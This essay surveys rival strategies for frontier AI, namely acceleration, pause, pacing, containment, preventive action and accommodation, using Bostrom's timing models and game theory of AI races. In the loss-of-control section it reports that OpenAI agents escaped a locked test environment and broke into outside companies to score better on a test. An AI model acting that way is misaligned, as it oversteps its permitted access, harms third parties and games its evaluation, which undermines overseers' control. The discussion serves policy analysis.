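# Rival Strategies for Frontier AI: Acceleration, Pause, Pacing, Containment, Preventive Action and Accommodation

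## What are the rival positions on building frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. A handful of companies lead the field, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Many people who build, study or regulate these models expect them to transform economies and the balance of power between states, but they disagree about what to do. Some want development to go faster, while others want it slowed, stopped or restricted to a few trusted developers. Some would threaten to sabotage a rival country's projects, and others would let development continue and prepare for its effects.

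### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called "weights" that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

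Developers then refine the model through post-training, showing it examples of good work or rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. Engineers add filters, as well as tools such as a web browser or a memory, which can turn the model into an "agent", a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company may keep the weights private and sell access, or it may publish them. Publishing them creates an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run, and the release can't be undone.

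Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer. A rule that covers only the initial training run would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

### Why compute is the input to watch

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The other technical inputs, data and algorithms, are information that a thief can copy, whereas chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make compute a good point of intervention. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable,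 because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. Regulators can measure it. Its supply chain is narrow, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Counting chips lets a government estimate who can train which AI models, and controlling chip sales lets it influence who does. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in China's ability to close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers. But Sastry and colleagues, many of whom are academics, base a similar view of compute's importance on the properties of the hardware.

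Sastry and colleagues list several limits to compute controls: better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, small specialised models can be dangerous, and controls give their targets a reason to evade them. Bengio and colleagues add distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher"; some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. Compute controls therefore work better against the development of a new frontier model than against the spread of capabilities that existing models already have.

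### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says one might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Several of the positions below make little sense to readers who think superintelligence is impossible or very remote.

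One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This already happens in part. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. In its full form, a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei holds that current AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. Barnett and Scher point out that the feedback loop might run through software alone, on existing chips. Export controls on new chips would then do little to stop it, though limits on the use of existing data centres still could.

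Loss of control has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is losing control of particular AI systems, as OpenAI did for a time. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Barnett and Scher use the broad sense, in which humanity loses its ability to steer the future for the better, possibly through extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. Most researchers look for a remedy in alignment, the practice of ensuring that an AI system has the objectives its developers intend. How hard alignment will be is one of the main questions that divide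 the camps.

### The six positions

Supporters of acceleration believe developers should build frontier AI as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should slow them down. They stress that delay would postpone AI's benefits and that coming second would be dangerous. When Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

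A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models that ends when stated conditions are met. Signatories of an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months. A ban has no planned end and usually covers only superintelligence. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want a halt that lasts until the field can justify confidence in resuming, which they think could take decades.

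Pacing means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. Amodei argued for it in two 2026 essays, and La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* likens his proposal to speed limits, with tests and audits before a model passes certain levels of capability. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request, which someone who opposes slowing down today could also support. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

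Containment means trying to keep dangerous AI capability from spreading to rival states or the public by controlling chips, model weights and know-how. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Preventive action means disabling a rival's AI project, or threatening to, before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which each power expects others to sabotage its bid for AI dominance.

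Accommodation means accepting that several actors will have advanced AI, and adjusting defences, institutions and relations between rivals so that people can live with it. Examples include repairing software flaws faster and screening commercial DNA orders. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made this kind of societal resilience a separate pillar of their research agenda because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They want both prevention and resilience, so accommodation does not require giving up restrictions.

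People use the word "containment" in three ways. It can mean containing a rival state, as in Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union, or containing a technology, as when governments try to keep bomb designs from spreading. Engineers also speak of containing an AI system inside a "sandbox", a closed environment that keeps its mistakes from doing harm outside. Containment as a political position covers states and technologies, while sandboxing is a safety technique that supporters of any of the six positions can adopt.

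Four questions separate the positions: whether anyone should build frontier AI, how fast, who should do it, and what to do about rivals.

| Position | Build it? | How fast? | By whom? | What about rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | As fast as possible | Whoever can, mainly private companies | Outrun them |
| Pause or ban | Not yet, or never in the case of superintelligence | Full stop | Nobody while the stop lasts | Bring them under the same stop |
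| Pacing | Yes | As fast as safety work allows | Existing developers, under outside checks | Agree on common limits |
| Containment | Yes | Left open, though a lead must last | A few trusted states or companies | Deny them chips, weights and know-how |
| Preventive action | Left open | Left open at home; rivals must stay below a danger point | Nobody who would gain a decisive advantage | Threaten or disable their projects |
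| Accommodation | Yes, or it will happen anyway | Left open | Several actors | Live with them and strengthen defences |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating whether to build frontier AI as the only question. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so a yes or no answer settles little. Supporters of a halt can accept that and still reply that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

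### How the positions combine

Acceleration and a full stop are incompatible, but most other pairs of positions can be combined, because containment, preventive action and accommodation do not specify how fast AI should be developed. The clearest example is Amodei, who supports both pacing and containment. The Decoder reported that in a June 2026 essay he called for tighter export controls on chips and a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries. In his September essay, he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

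The two halves of Amodei's plan are compatible to the extent that a lead provides time. A country a year ahead can spend some months on safety and still be ahead. But the lead is small. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the leading US companies rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The halves also conflict, because the plan ends in limits negotiated with authoritarian governments, including China, and export controls give China a reason to distrust the offer. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, read the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

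Pacing can also serve accommodation. After the July break-ins, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of acceleration, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic described a coordinated pause as a way to let social structures, as well as alignment research, catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

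### Two earlier maps of the options

Barnett and Scher's research agenda of May 2025 describes four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies make the main decisions; MIRI's *Summary* described the world of April 2026 as close to this scenario. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold back one another's projects by threatening to interfere with them.

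The agenda rates each scenario on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

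These ratings are judgements based on Barnett and Scher's stated assumptions that alignment is hard, that a halt is politically and technically feasible, and that defensive technology will often fail against AI-assisted attacks. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but its danger ratings seem to apply only to a halt that holds. A halt that one power secretly broke would be much more dangerous, so readers who doubt that a lasting agreement is possible have reason to think the top row understates the danger.

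The map has no separate category for pacing, and slowing competition among companies appears only as a research question under Light-Touch. Accommodation is covered only briefly, through "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in protective technology. Barnett and Scher doubt this will work because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. The only national project on the map is American, and China appears as the power that responds.

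An older comparison on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, examines which strategy suits which circumstances. Under cooperative development, several developers work within national and international rules and prioritise protective uses such as biodefence and cybersecurity, so that defences are in place before dangerous capabilities spread. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small alliance takes over its AI companies, legally or in practice, and races to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier work above a certain capability level, mainly by controlling large training runs.

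The comparison varies two things: how hard alignment is, and how soon AI could fully replace a human remote worker. Long timelines favour cooperative development, because rules and defences have time to mature. If timelines are shorter than about five years and alignment is fairly easy, the case for strategic advantage grows stronger, since the pressure to race leaves little room for cooperation. Very hard alignment favours a moratorium, because it no longer matters who builds a system that nobody can control. Extremely short timelines can also favour a moratorium, even if alignment is easier, since misuse and social upheaval would come too fast to manage.

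The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no initial preference, so it shows which strategy each variable favors, not which is best overall. It ranks a moratorium as the hardest to bring about. It also considers whether a government could change course later. A country can switch from cooperative development to either of the other strategies fairly easily, but one that has started an arms race will struggle to leave it. A moratorium is risky to end because, if chips keep improving while research stands still, progress may leap once the limits are lifted.

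None of the three strategies is acceleration for its own sake, because all of them take catastrophic risk as their starting point. Sabotage appears only as a tactic that a racing power might use, so deterrence between powers is not assessed as a strategy. Accommodation is covered only as part of cooperative development, which expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and tries to get defences ready in time. Pacing is not listed separately either. The advice is mainly for people who hope to influence Western governments.

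The two comparisons agree closely on what a moratorium and a national race would involve. They differ most over a world with several advanced AI developers, of which Barnett and Scher see no stable version. The Alignment Forum comparison makes cooperative development the default wherever it can work. Much of this disagreement depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Barnett and Scher largely assume it cannot, while the Alignment Forum comparison leaves the question open.

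## Why do some people want frontier AI built faster?

Both comparisons start from the danger of catastrophe, so neither presents the case for speed as its advocates would. Supporters make three separate arguments: that delay leads to avoidable deaths and lost wealth, that open competition keeps any one company or state from gaining too much power, and that technological progress is good in itself. A person can accept one and reject the others. Someone who wants to save lives may still want a pause just before deployment, and someone who fears concentrated power may accept a speed limit that binds every developer equally. Many accelerationists add that a rival will build the technology anyway, but this prediction about other people's behavior doesn't show that speed is desirable.

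### The cost of delay

Roughly 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, most of the people who die in a year without it could have been saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to dangerous surgery for a heart patient who will die without treatment.

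His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. Much depends on the 1,400 years: if AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

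Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In this second model people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. It follows that the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, x* is about 3%. At 10% a year it is about 19%. At 1% a year it is 69%, because waiting achieves so little that even terrible odds are not worth improving. The table shows some of the resulting delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

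| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

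Other assumptions change these figures. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes 10% of it a year. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 1.1 years.

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the time before launch into two stages. Until developers have a system capable enough to launch, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. After that, researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and today's risk is 20%, the best pause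 after it arrives is about nine months. If a decision-maker could skip the five-year wait, the best plan would be to build the system at once and then delay its launch for 1.3 years. Only the first part of this plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is acceleration.

The plan relies on a burst of safety progress that is assumed rather than measured. The model also places all the danger at the launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies during a test in July 2026. A pause of nine months or more may also exceed any developer's lead, which Bostrom himself puts at a few months, in which case the developer would need its rivals to pause too.

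People who agreed about the risk would still disagree about when to launch. The old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay in most variants of Bostrom's model. But the people who decide may weigh the risk differently from the public. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might lead such actors to launch sooner, with little reduction in the risk.

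The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, classes Bostrom's paper as AI accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom is more guarded than the label suggests. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but he lists many ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Better design might avoid some of these problems, such as rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Others could affect even a careful pause, which would leave people exposed for longer to threats that more advanced AI might have reduced.

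Economic growth is a weaker reason to build frontier AI faster than saving lives is. In a 2024 model that Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Prosperous people gain less from another doubling of income than from staying alive. Existing AI systems can also keep creating wealth while developers hold back the next generation, so a limit on frontier training would delay only part of AI's economic benefit.

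### A year's delay, worked through

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and that safe AI would prevent all the deaths that now occur. If developers launch today, each living person has an 80% chance of survival. If they wait a year, 0.75% of people die before the launch. On average, one in five of those people would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay lowers the average chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points (0.75% × 0.8). Waiting improves that chance overall if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to less than about 19.4%.

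If safety research during a year's delay removed 10% of the risk, the risk would fall by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. That is more than three times the 0.6-point reduction needed to offset the deaths AI would have prevented that year. Research that removed only 1% of the risk would lower it by 0.2 points, so the delay would lose more lives than it saved. Once delay stops reducing risk, each further year only adds deaths. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether safety researchers can make progress without more capable models to study. If AI would prevent only half as many deaths, the reduction needed to offset a year's delay would also halve, to about 0.3 points.

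The example favours delay more than Bostrom's model does. His death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%, is over three times the present rate because he spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will not die for decades. At 2.5%, a year's delay loses two percentage points, about as much as research that removes 10% of the risk would gain. This is why the delay in the table is eight months. At the present death rate, the same research would justify waiting until the risk was about 7%, which would take around ten years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people age in the meantime, but Bostrom's delays are clearly short partly because he spreads deaths evenly.

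He also says that a delay of 50 years might make sense if people became confident that a medical breakthrough would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although narrower AI systems might help bring it about.

### When future generations count

These results cover only people alive now. Suppose instead, again as an illustration, that humanity would last another million years if it survived AI. A year's delay would use up a millionth of that future, while a catastrophe would destroy all of it. With the same 20% risk, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.00008 percentage points, thousands of times less than the 0.6 points above. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile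 if they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

Superintelligence might protect people against other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all other threats combined, and tends to raise it if AI is the lesser danger. If the other threats carried a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that safe AI would remove, delay would have to cut AI risk by 0.08 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. People who consider only those alive today would require a far larger cut.

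Accelerationists can also appeal to the distant future. In a 2020 model that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner supposes that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this dangerous period, and could improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised the risk at first. The model deals with growth in general, and is hard to apply to frontier AI because the research that would bring the growth also creates the danger.

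A delay that achieves nothing means a steady loss of life for people alive today, but it matters very little over a million years, so the longer view leaves time to look for other ways to reduce the risk. McAleese suggests that enhancing human intelligence might be one. On either view, evidence that delay makes AI more dangerous would count against it, perhaps because the work moves to less careful developers or because chips accumulate and allow a sudden leap in AI.

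### Competition as a check on power

Supporters of open competition fear what a company or government could do with AI that nobody else has. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which they consider critical to American technological supremacy. Their venture capital firm invests in start-ups.

Critics applied this argument to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, because his company would help to set the limits. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated among the leading laboratories. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Nikesh Arora of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks called the campaign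 "a ninja move" that might serve both safety and commerce. Albergotti (2026) also gives a commercial explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

The worry about governments is more persuasive. A state that enforces a slowdown needs power over data centres and the people who use them, and Bostrom warns that this power could push society toward totalitarianism. If the rules exempted national security, development might move into the military, where the public sees less and a small group could more easily use AI to seize power.

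But few companies can compete at the frontier today. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry in the second quarter of the year, puts the cost of a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars. Only five companies had been able to spend that much, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were leading. A rule that covered only training runs on that scale would not affect a typical start-up, and it might help weaker competitors catch up. Faster development could make it harder for them to catch up if each generation of models cost more than the last.

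Competition could also end with the single dominant power that its supporters want to prevent, if recursive self-improvement gave the leading company an advantage that kept growing. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a company cannot withdraw them once people have copies. But that is a reason to favour wide access rather than speed, since a developer can publish its weights without hurrying to train the next model.

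### Progress as a good in itself

Effective accelerationism ("e/acc") is a movement that gained wide attention in 2023. Its supporters believe that unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, can solve universal problems such as poverty, war and climate change. They also hope that AI will help spread consciousness through the universe. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", also published in 2023, argues that technology is the source of wealth and happiness and that people should do everything possible to speed it up. Many readers treat it as a manifesto for the movement.

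Most of this argument values technology for its results, such as ending poverty or saving lives, rather than for its own sake, so the risks of moving faster still have to be weighed against the harms of delay. The hope of filling the universe with conscious life is more distinctive, but it gives little reason to hurry. Someone who values such a long future should care very little about a year's delay and a great deal about a catastrophe that might end it. An accelerationist could reply that AI systems would continue the project without humans, but this works only if those systems are conscious and want a future worth having.

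A more practical reason for impatience is the fear that a short delay will become a long one. In *How social media is saving the AI revolution*, Pethokoukis recalls that when he asked Andreessen in November 2023 why he was confident the next 50 years would not bring more stagnation, Andreessen said they probably would. Pethokoukis blames the media, activists and politicians for helping to suppress nuclear power, and he sees the same pattern in a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause all data centre construction. He imagines that if America blocked AI, it would be stagnant in 50 years, in a world dominated by an authoritarian China. Bostrom likewise worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Anyone who shares this fear has reason to oppose even a short pause if it lacks a clear exit condition.

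Some accelerationists, however, favor a planned slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." An accident that frightened governments into a shutdown could delay AI progress more than a planned slowdown would. Someone who wants the most progress over 20 years may therefore accept slower progress this year.

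### Who rejected a slowdown in autumn 2026

The most prominent opponent was Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. He said companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). But he also said they should never release a product before it is ready, and according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*, he considers the choice between speed and safety a false one. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and argued that existing laws were enough, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a “0% chance*. The same article cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The two estimates cover different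 periods, so Huang's does not directly contradict Hubinger's.

Huang gave his reasons more fully at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, according to Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*. He said that real failures have causes that engineers can find and fix with sandboxes and independent testing, which he compared to financial auditing. He also said that the probabilities people attach to the end of civilisation have no scientific basis, and recalled earlier alarms that did not come true on schedule, such as the prediction that AI would replace radiologists. He described recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar methods, and said that it happens inside the laboratory, away from the controls on finished products.

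A missed deadline is weak evidence that an event will never happen. The separation between laboratory and product is also less reassuring after the July break-ins, because checks on finished products come too late to stop an agent that escapes during testing. But Huang supports independent testing, which puts him closer to Amodei than his slogan suggests. They disagree mainly about whether a failed test should delay only the product or also the training of the next model. In August, Huang said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

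Huang had a large financial interest. According to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026), he owned about 3.61% of Nvidia, which had invested in cloud providers and leading AI laboratories, and he had pushed to keep access to the Chinese market. Nvidia announced his resignation in November.

Other executives said less about whether a slowdown was wise. Asianet Newsable reports that Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, expected demand for computing to stay strong regardless of how the debate ended. Broadcom's shares nevertheless fell 4.8% on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Gene Munster, a technology investor, predicted that competition would keep any slowdown small, like going from 200 to 195 miles an hour. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike argued that slowing frontier development would not remove the security problem, because dangerous models, some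 of them open-weight, already exist. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, and its shares rose nearly 14% that Monday. Kurtz's point is a good reason to strengthen defences now, but not to build more dangerous models sooner.

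## Does rivalry force companies and countries to race?

Some people who see no benefit in developing AI quickly still think that slowing down is impossible, because a company that holds back may lose customers to a competitor and a country may face a rival with better weapons. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make this argument precise and show when it fails.

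### The race argument

Two rivals must each decide whether to develop superintelligence or pause, without knowing what the other will do. A side that develops wins the prize if its rival pauses and avoids forfeiting it if its rival develops, so each side is better off developing either way. Both therefore develop, even if both would have preferred that neither did. On this view, a side that pauses alone only changes who wins, and an agreement to pause will collapse because each side gains by cheating.

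Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024, quoted in the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thinks that governments worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so the temptation to break out of the treaty would be too strong. Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons unused and still respond to an attack, but a country that has stopped developing AI has nothing to respond with once its rival switches on a superintelligence. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

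### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The race argument is that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt whatever they expect the other to hunt, so the outcome is stable whether both go for the stag or both chase hares. Cooperation requires confidence in the other hunter, but neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates.

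An illustrative example shows how the same rivalry can be either game. The winner of the race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. Each side loses 100 in a catastrophe and gets 0 if both pause. The chance of catastrophe is p′ if one side races alone and rises to p if both race, because each cuts corners to stay ahead. The lone racer's expected payoff is 10 − 100p′, and its rival's is −10 − 100p′. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from the race average to zero and each side's expected payoff is −100p.

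| What they do | Lower risk (p′ = 5%, p = 10%) | Higher risk (p′ = 20%, p = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | Racer 5, other side −15 | Racer −10, other side −30 |
| Both race | −10 each | −25 each |

At the lower risk, a side does better by racing whether its rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−10 against −15), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risk, the game becomes a stag hunt. A side should pause if its rival pauses (0 against −10), but should still race if its rival races (−25 against −30).

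This changes when p′ passes 10%, because the expected harm of racing alone then outweighs the prize. Mutual racing still remains stable as long as the second racer adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. If p′ were 20% and p were 35%, each side would do best to stop even if its rival carried on.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with slightly different payoffs. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. The post points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a joint pause could be stable. But heads of government would have to agree to the pause, and they may see the risk differently. If one government thinks p′ is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will race whatever the first does.

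The post also argues that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, because a side whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. But the more a side fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause too. In the higher-risk example, pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 33% likely to pause. If losing the race meant a loss of 40 rather than 10, that threshold would be 67%. A joint pause therefore remains possible in principle, but Ash's worry is a reason to demand better evidence of what the rival is doing.

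### How large is the temptation?

Supporters of racing often count the whole prize as the gain from going faster, but a country that slows down might still win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare a normal pace with an accelerated one that neglects safety. Their prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

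(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, x the slower country's chance of coming first, and c the cost to both countries of the added danger. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The temptation is then worth 20, and a shared cost of more than 20 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

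In this model someone always builds AGI, so it supports pacing more directly than a pause. It also assumes that both countries face the full added danger as soon as either accelerates, which makes racing the best response to a racing rival. If a second racer increased the danger further, staying out might be better.

Countries can also revise their plans, which gives them a chance to punish cheating. In a repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and each country keeps to the normal pace until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain cooperation if the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration does, and if AGI is probably many rounds away. When AGI is close, a country that cheats may win before the punishment begins. Countries also need to detect cheating in order to punish it, which is why Abraham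 and colleagues stress verification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race, and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a moratorium serves each state's interest

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

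In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The result depends on four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Technological uncertainty is how much luck, rather than capability, decides the winner.

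Racing against a rival that pauses brings a large gain in speed. If the two states are equally capable and uncertainty is low, it raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A high enough cost of losing control outweighs this gain. For equal rivals, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following thresholds for that cost:

| Conditions | A joint pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
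|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

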